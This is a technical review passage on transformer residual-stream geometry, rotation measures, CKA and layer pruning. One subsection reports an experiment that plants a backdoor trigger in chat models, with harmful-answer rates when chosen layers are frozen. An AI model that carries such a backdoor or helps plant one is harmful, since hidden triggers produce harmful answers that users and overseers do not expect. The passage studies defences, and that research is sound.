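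Having more rows than dimensions may still not be enough. If the stream has variance s² in each of k weak directions, and the layer adds uncorrelated updates with variance f² there, chance correlations outweigh the signal in those directions unless the number of rows n is well above k·f²/s². With 3,000 weak directions and updates that have ten times the stream's variance there, n must be well above 30,000. These directions hardly affect the remainder, but each one counts as much as a strong direction in ‖R − I‖.

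Chance also improves the fit. With 10,000 rows and 768 dimensions, two unrelated isotropic layers have an overall cosine of about 0.24 after the best rotation.

A stretch can look like a rotation even with unlimited data. If a layer stretches the original four points by a factor of 1.5 along one diagonal and halves them along the other, Procrustes gives a turn of 17°, although the map contains no rotation. The first coordinate has more variance than the second, so it counts more in the fit. This happens whenever the directions of the stretch don't line up with the principal components.

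Fitting R separately on two disjoint sets of texts shows whether R is stable, and testing it on texts left out of the fit shows whether it predicts anything. The layers could still differ by a stretch as well as a rotation. To rule that out, a researcher can fit a general linear map to the data and extract its rotation separately.

### A nearly constant rotation in six language models

In *An Analysis of Residual-Stream Geometry Across Transformer Depth*, Bhattacharya and Kolli (2026) applied both measures to six instruction-tuned models as they generated code and translated between languages. Relative displacement was typically larger in early and late layers than in the middle third. Within each model, it hardly varied between tasks. The size of the rotation was nearly constant with depth, while the remainder varied and was largest at the last transition. When the models generated text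 in languages other than English, both displacement and remainder were larger at the final layer. Bhattacharya and Kolli present these results as descriptions, not as measures of effort or causal explanations.

The constant rotation size could be a sampling effect. The random value √(2d) depends only on the width, which is the same at every layer. If noise determines most of R, the measured size will be constant across depth whatever the layers do. The remainder can still vary, because it depends mainly on directions with high variance. Bhattacharya and Kolli found this pattern, and according to Oskin, they caution that their rotation sizes may equal √(2d) and reflect nothing the model learned.

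This problem arises easily at a width of 4,096. With 1,000 rows, the data leave at least 3,097 dimensions undetermined, and these alone give a distance of about 79, compared with 90.5 for a fully random rotation. Comparing the measured sizes with √(2d) and repeating the fit with more rows would show whether the sizes are really constant.

In *Transformer Dynamics*, Fernando and Guitchounts found strong continuity in individual coordinates from layer to layer, which makes a real turn of that size unlikely. A random rotation would spread each coordinate over all the others, so a coordinate's values at one layer would hardly correlate with its values at the next. If the stream varied equally in all directions and changed only by a uniform turn, a 60° turn would lower a coordinate's correlation to 0.5. Adding new content also lowers the correlation, so a given correlation allows less rotation.

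Addition produces this continuity along any fixed direction, not just along the coordinate axes. Fernando and Guitchounts call it notable because the residual stream has no built-in axes. The continuity is evidence against large rotations between layers, but it is little evidence about whether the axes are special. Elhage and colleagues studied that question and provisionally traced the special axes of trained models to the Adam optimizer. They ruled out layer normalization and limited numerical precision as causes.

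### Rotation and new content in 12-layer models

Oskin also measured rotation between layers in the five GPT-2-sized models, which differed only in their random seed. Oskin fitted one rotation for each transition between layers, using about 250,000 token vectors, then tested it on a set of concepts not used in the fit. The rotation predicted the concepts' positions in the next layer with an R² of 0.93, compared with 0.76 when assuming that their positions had not changed.

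The rotation therefore explains 71% of the change, cutting the unexplained share from 24% to 7%. The average turn was 29° per layer. If every concept turned by that angle without changing length, the no-motion prediction would have an R² of 0.75, close to the measured value.

Sampling noise is unlikely to explain the rotation. A 29° turn corresponds to a distance of 13.9, well below the random value of 39.2, and the rotation kept 98–99% of its agreement on separate sets of inputs.

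Over longer spans, and for token vectors instead of concepts, a rotation explains much less:

| Span | Change explained by rotation | New content | Growth in vector length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layers 1–6 | 0.33 | 81% | 1.59 times |
| Layers 8–11 | 0.38 | 64% | 1.74 times |

Here "new content" is the part of the later state that is orthogonal to the rotated earlier state. The two shares add up to 114% in the first row, so they can't be parts of the same total, although Oskin calls them complementary.

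The model's prediction appears in the late span. On average, the final answer becomes the top candidate at layer 9.2 and stays there. The low rotation share, the new content and the growth in length suggest that the model adds the answer to the stream rather than rotating existing content towards it. This is consistent with measurements of each sublayer's contribution, which show that the last few feed-forward layers supply almost all of the answer's score and the final one alone supplies about a third.

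Oskin also looked for groups of tokens whose representations might rotate between layers with little added to them, fitting a separate rotation to each of 44 common token types. Among the strongest candidates, mostly function words and punctuation, rotation explained only 20% of the change on average. The highest figure in any run was 50%.

As a control, Oskin inserted a fixed quarter turn between two layers. Procrustes recovered the rotation with a share of 1.00 when applied to the inserted step alone. This confirms that the method detects a pure rotation.

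It doesn't show that the method detects a rotation mixed with other changes. In models trained with the quarter turn in place, rotation explained about 0.38 of the transition across the turn, no more than the 0.36 to 0.39 it explained across the late span in ordinary models. This would follow if Oskin measured the share against the second layer, since rotating X beforehand doesn't change how closely it can be fitted to Y.

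Oskin's conclusion that the network performs no rotation at any depth is therefore too strong, and it is hard to reconcile with the 29° turn. The results support the narrower claim that there is a moderate turn between neighbouring layers, but that most of the change over several layers is new content.

Oskin describes each layer's update by the linear map A that best predicts it from the residual stream, and measures the turn as the rotation contained in I + A. A symmetric A would only stretch the stream, but the measured maps are far from symmetric. Their antisymmetric part has a share of 0.675 to 0.687, compared with 0.706 for a random matrix. A layer reads from the stream and writes to it with separate weights, so nothing forces A to be symmetric, and the turn can arise without serving a special purpose.

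Procrustes finds the rotation in XᵀX(I + A), which generally equals the rotation in I + A only if the stream varies equally in all directions. So some of the 29° could come from stretching, as in the four-point example.

Individual directions can still turn a long way over many layers. *Geometric Evolution Maps* found an average cosine of 0.285 between a concept's direction at the start and at the end of the layers where it forms, and the cosine was below 0.1 in 15.4% of cases. Successive 29° turns in unrelated directions would bring the cosine down to that average after about nine layers.

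### Tracking the directions used for prediction

A researcher can also follow only the part of the stream that carries the prediction. *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (Lombardo, Trimigno and Cagnoni, 2026) uses representation lenses, which are linear maps with an added constant, trained to predict the next token from an intermediate layer. At each layer, the k directions that matter most to this map span what the paper calls the predictive readout subspace.

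They then compare these subspaces across depth on the Grassmann manifold, the space whose points are all the k-dimensional subspaces. Two layers are close on this manifold if the angles between their subspaces are small. The resulting profile divides the models' depth into three phases.

This comparison detects a rotation that moves the subspace to new directions, but not one that turns vectors within the subspace. For example, two layers could use the same 50 directions for prediction but assign different tokens to each. Oskin also notes that the method compares layers with each other, so it doesn't show how close a layer's content is to the fixed directions of the model's final readout.

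### How a layer responds to small changes

In *Dynamics of the Transformer Residual Stream*, Fernando and Guitchounts (2026) call the early layers of language models "rotation-dominated". The term describes how a layer responds to a small change in its input, not whether the layer rotates the whole set of token vectors.

They calculated the Jacobian of each layer in Llama 3.1 8B, OLMo 3 7B and Gemma 4 E4B. The Jacobian is the matrix J that converts a small change in the layer's incoming vector into the resulting change in its outgoing one. For each of 1,000 text samples, they passed the last token's vector through each layer without the rest of the text, so the results leave out the influence of other tokens. They then averaged the Jacobians over the samples.

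The paper's main measure, self-alignment, is the overlap between the 64 input directions to which a layer responds most strongly and the 64 output directions in which those responses appear. It is 1 for a symmetric matrix and about 0.016 for unrelated directions in Llama and OLMo.

| Model | Early layers | Middle layers | Late layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3 7B, untrained | 0.64 | 0.95 | 0.98 |
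| OLMo 3 7B, trained | 0.43 | 0.65 | 0.86 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.07 | 0.30 | 0.56 |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 0.005 | 0.06 | 0.66 |

The untrained OLMo model is nearly symmetric beyond its early layers, so the low values in the middle of the trained model come from training. The rise towards the final layers mostly reflects the skip connection. When the researchers subtracted the skip connection's contribution, leaving J − I, self-alignment in Llama stayed below about 0.20 at every layer.

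A low value means that a change along one direction mainly affects other directions. This isn't a rotation in the sense used here, because a rotation scales all directions equally, while in Llama's early layers the most amplified direction grows about a million times as much as the least amplified one.

The combined effect of all the layers is even less like a rotation. A sequence of rotations would preserve all 4,096 dimensions, but small changes to Llama's input affect its output through an effective 6.7 dimensions.

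Fernando and Guitchounts also report that about 98% of the averaged Jacobians' eigenvalues are complex, which indicates rotation within a plane. But most large matrices have mostly complex eigenvalues. A 4,096 by 4,096 matrix of random numbers has only about 51 real eigenvalues on average, so nearly 99% are complex.

A Jacobian can't replace a Procrustes fit, because it can differ considerably from the best linear fit to a whole population of vectors. Oskin compared the Jacobian with the best linear fit in the 12-layer models and found a cosine of 0.44 between them. For synthetic, normally distributed vectors with the same mean and covariance, the cosine was 0.98. The two differ because the layers are non-linear and real token vectors aren't normally distributed.

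### Weak coordination and coupled layers

Fernando and Guitchounts found little coordination between neighbouring layers. They compared the main output directions of one layer with the main input directions of the next. The overlap was 0.016 in Llama, exactly what chance would give, and 0.032 in trained OLMo. Subtracting the skip connection raised OLMo's average to 0.060, with values of 0.09 to 0.15 in layers 6 to 14, but Llama showed no such peak.

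An earlier study seems to have found the opposite. *Transformer Block Coupling and Its Correlation with Generalization in LLMs* (Aubry, Meng and colleagues, 2024) examined 38 language models and found that the main directions of different layers' Jacobians line up. This coupling was absent in untrained models and grew during training, especially between adjacent layers. It was stronger in models with better benchmark scores.

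The two results are compatible because the measurements compare different directions. Aubry and colleagues compared inputs with inputs and outputs with outputs. Two layers can be strongly coupled because both respond to directions p and write to directions q. But if p and q are unrelated, the first layer's output doesn't feed the second layer's main input, and coordination is at chance level. The data also differ, since Aubry and colleagues left out the skip connection throughout and kept the surrounding text.

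In a theoretical argument, Aubry and colleagues also assume that the input and output directions within each layer match. The low self-alignment of J − I in Llama contradicts that assumption, at least for the averaged Jacobians.

They also measured how straight a token's path through the layers is, after rescaling every step to length 1. Their score is the number of steps divided by the distance from start to finish, so a straight line scores 1. Trained models averaged 4.25 and untrained ones 6.54. For comparison, 32 mutually perpendicular steps, one per layer, would score √32, or about 5.7. Training makes the paths straighter, but they are still far from the straight line that the geodesic theory assumes.

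### Rotations between training runs

McCann fitted rotations between Pythia-70m models with different seeds and found that they were as large as random rotations. Their distance from the identity averaged 31.99 over seven points in the residual stream, compared with about √(2·512) = 32.00 for random rotations. The eigenvalues of the fitted rotations also matched those of random ones.

Noise is not the main explanation for these numbers, although it could produce them on its own. The rotations let an autoencoder trained on one model reconstruct another model's activations, so they must be roughly right in the directions that carry most of the variance, though not necessarily in those that carry little.

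McCann also compared layer 3 at two stages of one training run, steps 3,000 and 143,000. An autoencoder trained on one stage reconstructed the other worse than predicting the average would, but with a rotation it explained 73% of the variance. The rotation's distance from the identity was 16.81.

McCann interprets this as covering about half the volume of possible rotations, but distance doesn't measure volume. A distance of 16.81 means that the average cosine between a direction and its rotated version is 0.72. Every direction could have turned by 44°, or 28% of the dimensions could have rotated randomly while the rest stayed fixed.

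The same ambiguity affects a two-layer model that McCann trained on bracket sequences. Between two late stages of training, the distance was 10.4 at the input embedding and about 3 at the last points in the stream. The random value for the model's 64 dimensions is 11.3. McCann concludes that the drift is concentrated at the input.

But the input there has nine meaningful tokens and a six-dimensional position code, so it spans at most 15 dimensions. The other 49 dimensions would add about 9.9 to the distance even if there were no rotation. An autoencoder also transferred between the two stages without any rotation applied, explaining at least 90% of the variance at every point. That would be surprising if the stages differed by a nearly random rotation.

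Oskin found a similar mismatch between seeds in the 12-layer models. After two models were aligned by their final readouts, the concept directions in one were on average 89.7° from those in the other, compared with 91.4° for a random orientation. Repeating the measurement within one model gave about 20°, which is the noise level.

Rotations can also align the representations of models trained on different languages. *Cross-Lingual Alignment Without Joint Training* (2026) fitted a rotation between separately trained monolingual models at each of 13 layers. After the rotation, the nearest match was correct in up to 98.1% of cases for English and French and 98.7% for English and Russian, with the best results in the middle layers. The remaining difference between the representations was spread over many directions outside the main components. More flexible maps, including a small neural network,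 did not improve the matching.

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) considers why such models might differ by a rotation and not by an arbitrary linear map. If one could stretch the stream at some layer and undo the stretch in the later weights, the angles between a model's directions would be arbitrary. RMSNorm prevents this because it allows only a rotation with uniform scaling. This fixes the angles within each model but doesn't require two models to have the same angles. Empirically, language and vision models do agree approximately up to a rotation, and the agreement increases with depth and model size.

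## Whether similar layers do redundant work

Many papers on model compression infer that layers with similar outputs do redundant work and can be deleted or merged. For neighbouring layers, the reasoning is that if a layer changes the residual stream only slightly, from x to x + f, then skipping it gives the rest of the network nearly the same input and should hardly change the prediction.

Treating a layer as redundant because its input and output are similar assumes that later layers don't amplify small changes. If the layer adds an update f to the residual stream, skipping the layer changes the model's output by approximately Jf, where J is the Jacobian of all the later layers combined. A similarity score depends on f but not on J. For example, if f is perpendicular to the stream and 5% as long, the cosine similarity between the layer's input and output is 0.999, whether the later layers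 are insensitive to its direction or amplify it a hundredfold.

Concluding from a high CKA score that two layers do redundant work requires further assumptions. Changes in low-variance components barely affect the score and rotations don't affect it at all, but either can affect later layers.

Similar outputs from layers far apart don't suggest that the layers perform similar operations. If one layer reverses the changes made by the ten before it, its output resembles the residual stream as it was before those ten, even though all eleven layers changed the stream.

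### Merging neighbouring layers

In *A Sliding Layer Merging Method for Efficient Depth-Wise Pruning in LLMs*, Ding, Zhu and colleagues (2025) computed CKA between the layers of Llama 2 7B, Llama 3 8B and Vicuna 7B, a fine-tuned Llama model. Groups of middle layers were highly similar to each other. The first two layers and the last one were less similar to the rest, so the researchers exclude them from merging.

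The method starts near the top of the network and merges each layer with the ones below it by adding the differences between their weights to the weights of a base layer. If the full difference between two layers were added to one of them, the result would be the other layer, so merging a pair would be the same as deleting one of them.

After each merge, the method runs the merged and original models on a few texts and takes the cosine similarity of their final hidden states. If the similarity exceeds a threshold, the method adds another layer to the merge. Otherwise, it starts a new merge lower down. CKA therefore motivates the method, but the choice of layers depends on this final-state similarity, which also reflects how later layers amplify the changes. A short round of fine-tuning follows.

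The table gives average accuracy on seven multiple-choice benchmarks, where guessing would score about 36%. Depth methods remove whole layers, while width methods remove parts of layers, such as attention heads.

| Model | Share pruned | Original | Sliding merging | Best other depth method | Best width method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 20% | 66.8 | 61.9 | 58.4 | 60.7 |
| Llama 2 7B | 35% | 66.8 | 51.9 | 52.3 | 52.4 |
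| Vicuna 7B | 20% | 65.9 | 62.6 | 60.9 | 61.7 |
| Vicuna 7B | 35% | 65.9 | 56.3 | 53.5 | 54.6 |
| Llama 3 8B | 20% | 70.2 | 67.0 | 63.3 | 65.9 |

Merging beats the other methods in four of these five cases. But at 35%, Llama 2 7B loses almost half of its margin over guessing, and merging does slightly worse than the alternatives. The width methods score close to merging in every case without using the similarity between layers, so the results are only weak evidence that similarity makes layers dispensable.

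### Grouping layers that need not be neighbours

Usama and Jung's graph-guided method also groups layers that aren't adjacent. To halve a model with L layers, it treats the similarity matrix as a graph and divides the layers into L/2 groups. From each group it keeps the layer that changes its input most, as measured by cosine similarity, and deletes the rest. They then fine-tune the compressed model for 500 steps with LoRA, which trains small additions to the weights. They call the method "fusion", but it doesn't combine any weights.

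They compared it with several methods under the same fine-tuning. ShortGPT deletes the layers that change their input least, and DeltaLLM shares weights between neighbouring layers, with small corrections. The table gives perplexity (lower is better) on Wikipedia text after halving the number of layers.

| Model | Original | ShortGPT | DeltaLLM | Graph-guided fusion | Similarity measure used |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
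| Qwen3-4B | 13.2 | 116.2 | 84.5 | 58.2 | CKA |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 6.7 | 44.9 | 35.6 | 26.7 | Cosine |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 5.1 | 32.5 | 28.0 | 24.2 | Cosine |
| Gemma-2-2B | 10.1 | 68.4 | 61.2 | 54.6 | CKA |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 6.4 | 42.8 | 38.3 | 35.3 | Cosine |
| SmolLM3-3B | 9.5 | 41.8 | 40.5 | 39.9 | CKA |
| Mistral-7B | 5.4 | 28.4 | 32.8 | 32.2 | Cosine |

Fusion had a lower perplexity than ShortGPT on 12 of 13 models, and the difference was statistically significant on 10. The advantage depends on heavy compression. When the methods removed only a third of the layers, ShortGPT or DeltaLLM did slightly better on all three models tested.

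The deleted layers were not redundant. Across the 13 models, perplexity after fusion was 2.7 to 6.6 times the original. In Qwen2.5-7B, accuracy on five reasoning benchmarks fell from 72.9% to 55.5%, compared with 35% for guessing. Before fine-tuning, that model's perplexity was 2,280, so most of the recovery came from training the remaining layers to compensate.

The similarity between a model's layers also didn't predict how much its perplexity rose when the model was halved. In Gemma-2-2B, every pair of layers has a CKA of at least 0.8, yet halving the model raised perplexity 5.4-fold. In Qwen3-4B, only 23% of pairs reach 0.8, and perplexity rose 4.4-fold.

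In Usama and Jung's results for 13 models, fusion tends to improve less on the best baseline when the ratio of non-adjacent to adjacent similar pairs is higher. The rank correlation between the ratio and the improvement is about −0.55. SmolLM3-3B has the highest ratio, 15.9, and an improvement of only 1.6%, while Qwen3-4B has the lowest ratio, 3.6, and an improvement of 31%. This contradicts their claim that fusion's lead over adjacent-only methods is largest where non-adjacent similar pairs most outnumber adjacent ones.

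The researchers also skipped each layer of Qwen2.5-7B, one at a time. Layers 0 to 2 and 25 to 27 belong to one group because their outputs are similar, but skipping one of them raised perplexity by 312 on average. Skipping one of layers 7 to 17 raised it by about 4, which is still more than half of the original perplexity of 6.7.

The method keeps only layer 27 from the group of six. It orders the remaining layers by the lowest layer number in each group, so layer 27 would replace layer 0 as the first layer of the compressed model. Similar outputs are a poor reason to expect layer 27 to perform the same function as layer 0.

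### When cosine similarity fails to separate layers

Cosine similarity is usually better than CKA for choosing which layers to delete. In a simpler version of the fusion method on Qwen2.5-7B, grouping layers by cosine gave a perplexity of 35.0, while grouping them by CKA gave 48.9, worse than ShortGPT's 42.5. *Does the VGGT Family Need All Its Layers?* (2026), a study of 3D vision models, reports that earlier work on two compression methods, LaCo and ReplaceMe, also compared the two measures and favoured cosine. One likely reason is that cosine compares vectors in the coordinates that later layers use, while CKA ignores rotations.

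In four of the 13 models (SmolLM3-3B, Qwen3-1.7B, Qwen3-4B and Gemma-2-2B), cosine similarity put 46% to 58% of the layers into a single group, while the largest group under CKA held 22% to 29%. Usama and Jung therefore switch to CKA if one group under cosine holds more than 40% of the layers, or if the group sizes are too uneven by an entropy measure. The rule uses only the similarity matrix, not the test results. Using cosine in those four models would have raised perplexity by 25.3 on average, and using CKA in the other nine would have raised it by 9.3.

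A large shared component could explain the failure, because the method takes cosines without centering the vectors. Suppose a vector common to all texts and layers accounts for 95% of each vector's squared length. The cosine between any two layers is then at least 0.90, even if they arrange the texts very differently. CKA removes the common part before comparing layers. Taking the cosine of centered vectors would test this explanation.

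Averaging over tokens causes a different problem in Mistral-7B, where 5% of the token positions account for 68% of the variance across positions, compared with 14% to 16% in two other models. Replacing the cosine similarity of averaged vectors with CKA over all tokens lowered Mistral-7B's perplexity from 32.2 to 29.9, still above ShortGPT's 28.4. The same replacement made the results worse in the other two models.

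A few tokens with massive activations are a more plausible cause than Mistral's sliding-window attention, which Usama and Jung blame. Sliding-window attention limits how far back a token can attend, but Mistral's window spans 4,096 tokens and their texts have only 128, so the limit can't explain their data.

### Change points and fine-tuning

CKA has a better record at predicting which layers fine-tuning will change. Liu, Hsiung and colleagues (2025), in *Spectral Insights into Data-Oblivious Critical Layers in Large Language Models*, took five chat and instruction-tuned models and calculated each layer's average CKA with its neighbours:

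δₗ = (1/2k) Σⱼ CKA(Xₗ, Xₗ₊ⱼ), for j from −k to k, leaving out 0

They used last-token vectors and mostly set k = 2, which compares each layer with four others. A low δ marks a change point. They then fine-tuned each model on five datasets, reset five consecutive layers to their weights from before fine-tuning, and measured the loss. A large rise in loss means that fine-tuning had made important changes to those layers.

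In Llama 2 7B Chat, the representation shifts between layers 8 and 14 on all five datasets and changes little after layer 15. The ranking of layers by δ was similar across datasets, with correlations of 0.76 to 0.95. The next table gives the rank correlation between δ and the loss after restoring the old weights.

| Model | Alpaca | Dolly | GSM8K | BoolQ | OpenBookQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B Chat | −0.88 | −0.85 | −0.84 | −0.84 | −0.86 |
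| Llama 2 13B Chat | −0.83 | −0.81 | −0.90 | −0.82 | −0.90 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | −0.87 | −0.83 | −0.97 | −0.95 | −0.72 |
| Llama 3.2 3B Instruct | −0.83 | −0.74 | −0.96 | −0.86 | −0.51 |
| Phi-3-mini | −0.73 | −0.53 | −0.70 | −0.54 | −0.80 |
| Llama 2 7B (base) | −0.31 | −0.28 | −0.11 | −0.25 | 0.15 |

In the chat models, fine-tuning tends to matter most in the layers that differ most from their neighbours before fine-tuning. When Liu and colleagues varied k from 1 to 3 on two of the datasets, the correlation in Llama 2 7B Chat stayed between −0.64 and −0.92.

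These correlations rest on few independent observations, because neighbouring windows overlap and a 32-layer model has only about six separate windows of five layers. The overlap makes both curves vary smoothly with depth, and two smooth curves can match by coincidence. The relationship also doesn't hold for every transformer, since it was weak for the base model, which has the same architecture as Llama 2 7B Chat.

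To find out what drives δ, Liu and colleagues applied CCA to the top principal components of neighbouring layers. The first component was almost the same throughout Llama 2 7B Chat. CCA on the top three components followed the CKA curve, with sharp drops at layers 4 and 12, but CCA on the top ten didn't. The rank correlation between the top-three CCA and δ was 0.86 to 0.95 on four datasets. On Alpaca it was 0.41, and adding a fourth component raised it to 0.79. Because CKA weights components by their variance, such a result is likely whenever a few components hold most of the variance.

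Liu and colleagues then removed components at layer 12 while the model was running. Removing the first component changed the wording of answers to science questions, but 87% kept their meaning. When the first three were removed, the model explained and assessed each option instead of answering briefly. Removing three at layer 6 or 20 didn't have this effect. They conclude that the second and third components help turn reasoning into a conclusion, but their evidence is a handful of sample answers.

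Two experiments used the score. In the first, training only the five layers with the lowest δ reduced the loss faster than training the five with the highest, and came close to matching training the whole model. In the second, the researchers tried to plant a backdoor, a hidden phrase that makes a model give harmful answers.

| Layers frozen while planting the backdoor | Llama 2 7B Chat | Llama 2 13B Chat | Phi-3-mini |
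|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.0% | 22.0% | 74.3% |
| Five with the highest δ | 17.7% | 12.7% | 51.7% |
| Five with the lowest δ | 9.0% | 2.2% | 42.7% |

The figures are the shares of answers that GPT-4 judged maximally harmful. Freezing any five layers helped, and freezing the change points helped more. A control that froze random layers from the same depths would test whether CKA adds information beyond depth.

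Ogawa and colleagues used the same idea to save computation, applying LoRA only to the half of the layers whose input and output had the lowest CKA. For the encoder DeBERTa-v3, the average score on a set of language tasks fell from 88.5 to 88.2. Choosing layers by Fisher score, which estimates how sensitive the loss is to each layer's weights, gave 80.8. For RoBERTa, the two selection methods scored nearly the same. On math and coding tasks, training half the layers improved most results for Llama 2 7B and Mistral-7B and slightly lowered those for Gemma-7B.

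These results do not show that layers with high CKA are redundant, because the layers stay in the model throughout. A layer that needs no retraining may still be necessary.

### Changing CKA without changing the output

The best-known evidence against reading function into CKA comes from image networks. Davari, Horoi and colleagues (2022), in *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning*, proved what happens when some of a layer's points move a distance c in one direction and the rest stay put. If ρ is the share that stays, m is the average of those points before the move, and γ is the effective dimension, then as c grows

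CKA → ρ/(1 − ρ) · ‖m‖² / mean(‖x‖²) · √γ

The result follows because a large shift makes the contrast between moved and unmoved points the only component that matters. CKA then measures how much of the original variance lay along that contrast. In the four-point example, moving b and d down lowers CKA from 1 towards 0.24, although a classifier that checks the sign of the second coordinate still labels all four points correctly. Moving a single typical point among 10,000, with γ = 50, lowers CKA to about 0.0007.

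In a test on a small image classifier, moving a layer's representations of one class of images away from the others, without crossing the boundaries between classes, reduced CKA with the original layer to nearly 0. A single linear classifier could still classify images from either version of the layer with over 90% accuracy.

Davari and colleagues also retrained the network to keep its outputs while changing its CKA matrix. Its accuracy was 85.9% before retraining, 85.5% after they made all layers similar by CKA, and 85.4% after they made them dissimilar. They also produced CKA matrices that looked like a carrot and a Christmas tree. Retraining changed the matrices partly by moving the representations of a group of images from one class far from the rest.

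Deliberate manipulation doesn't show that CKA misleads in ordinary models, and Davari and colleagues say that some of these changes may not arise in many applications. But massive activations in language models are a naturally occurring case, in which a few tokens move far in one direction.

*Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching* (2025) also compares CKA with a functional test on image models. The test, called stitching, joins the early layers of one network to the later layers of another and checks whether the combined network works. CKA scores could differ considerably from the stitching results.

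### Missing a change that matters

Davari and colleagues lowered CKA without harming the network. Ding, Denain and Steinhardt showed the opposite error in 2021. They deleted components from BERT, and CKA did not detect the change until most were gone and sentiment accuracy had fallen from 80% to 63%.

They also built a broader benchmark. For each set of representations, they took the most accurate one as a reference and checked whether representations further from it differed more in accuracy. The table gives the rank correlations for BERT models, where a higher value means that the similarity measure tracks differences in accuracy better.

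| What varies | What the accuracy measures | CKA | Procrustes | PWCCA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer and training run | Sentiment | 0.91 | 0.89 | 0.83 |
| Components deleted and training run | Sentiment | 0.75 | 0.86 | 0.87 |
| Fine-tuning run | Sentence pairs with misleading word overlap | 0.46 | 0.55 | 0.57 |
| Pretraining and fine-tuning run | Sentence pairs with numbers | 0.12 | 0.07 | 0.03 |

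CKA does best when layers differ in depth and worst of the three measures when small components are missing. Deleting a layer can remove such components, so the high correlation in the first row doesn't mean CKA can reliably show which layers are safe to delete. The last row shows that two models can behave differently on unusual inputs without any of the measures detecting it.

### Deleting layers from current language models

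*Rethinking Layer Relevance in Large Language Models Beyond Cosine Similarity* (Hinostroza, Toro Icarte and colleagues, 2026) tested the inference directly by removing each of the 28 middle layers of Pythia, Mistral and OLMo in turn and measuring accuracy on ten datasets. The study left out the first two and last two layers, which are clearly important.

The correlation between how much a layer rotates its input and the change in accuracy when the layer is removed was −0.46 in Pythia, −0.23 in Mistral and −0.15 in OLMo. The correlations are negative, as expected, because removing layers that rotate their input more lowers accuracy more. But rotation accounts for only 21%, 5% and 2% of the variation in accuracy change. Ranking layers by cosine similarity put 93.8% of them in the wrong position, barely better than the 96.4% expected from a random order.

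Layer 16 of OLMo is the clearest case where similarity fails to indicate redundancy. The layer barely changes the direction of the residual stream, yet removing it cut accuracy by 66% on average and left the model at chance level on one science benchmark.

Hinostroza and colleagues also prove that no degree of similarity between a layer's input and output guarantees that the layer is safe to remove. For any labelled set of distinct texts and any small ε, they construct a transformer that answers every item correctly but gets every item wrong when one layer is removed. That layer changes the direction of the residual stream less than any other, with an average 1 − cosine of ε between its input and output. It adds a small signal that later layers amplify, while other layers make large changes in dimensions that the prediction never uses.

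A layer's importance also depends on the task, and a single similarity score doesn't measure that dependence. Removing layer 14 of OLMo lowered accuracy by about 41% on math instructions and about 1% on code. Removing layer 23 of Mistral improved the math result by about 25% and lowered the code result by 6%.

This study tested cosine similarity, not CKA. CKA is unlikely to rank single layers better, because it gives even less weight to weak signals than cosine similarity does.

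### Which intervention settles a given case

Similarity scores are most reliable for broad contrasts. They distinguish a model's first and last layers from its middle layers, where removing a single layer usually does less harm, and in chat models CKA indicates the region that fine-tuning will change. They are unreliable for ranking the middle layers, where they would be most useful for compression. They are misleading when later layers amplify a small change, when one component dominates the score, or when distant layers have similar outputs for different reasons.

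| Question | Intervention | Comparison it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Does the model need this layer for a task? | Skip it, with no further training | Skipping other layers at a similar depth |
| Can a group of layers go? | Skip them all at once | Random groups of the same size |
| Can the other layers take over the work? | Delete the layers, then fine-tune | The same fine-tuning after deleting random layers |
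| Does merging preserve what both layers did? | Merge them | Deleting one of them |
| Did fine-tuning depend on these layers? | Restore their old weights | Restoring other layers at a similar depth |

Researchers need to test the removal of a group of layers directly, because the resulting loss isn't simply the sum of the losses from removing each layer alone. If two layers supply the same information, the model can do without either one but not without both.

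Skipping each layer of a 32-layer model in turn takes 32 evaluations, which require much more computation than a similarity matrix but no training. When Hinostroza and colleagues used the results to prune Llama 3 8B, accuracy on HellaSwag, a test of choosing plausible continuations, stayed above 75% with 22% of the layers removed. Pruning by cosine similarity made accuracy drop much sooner.
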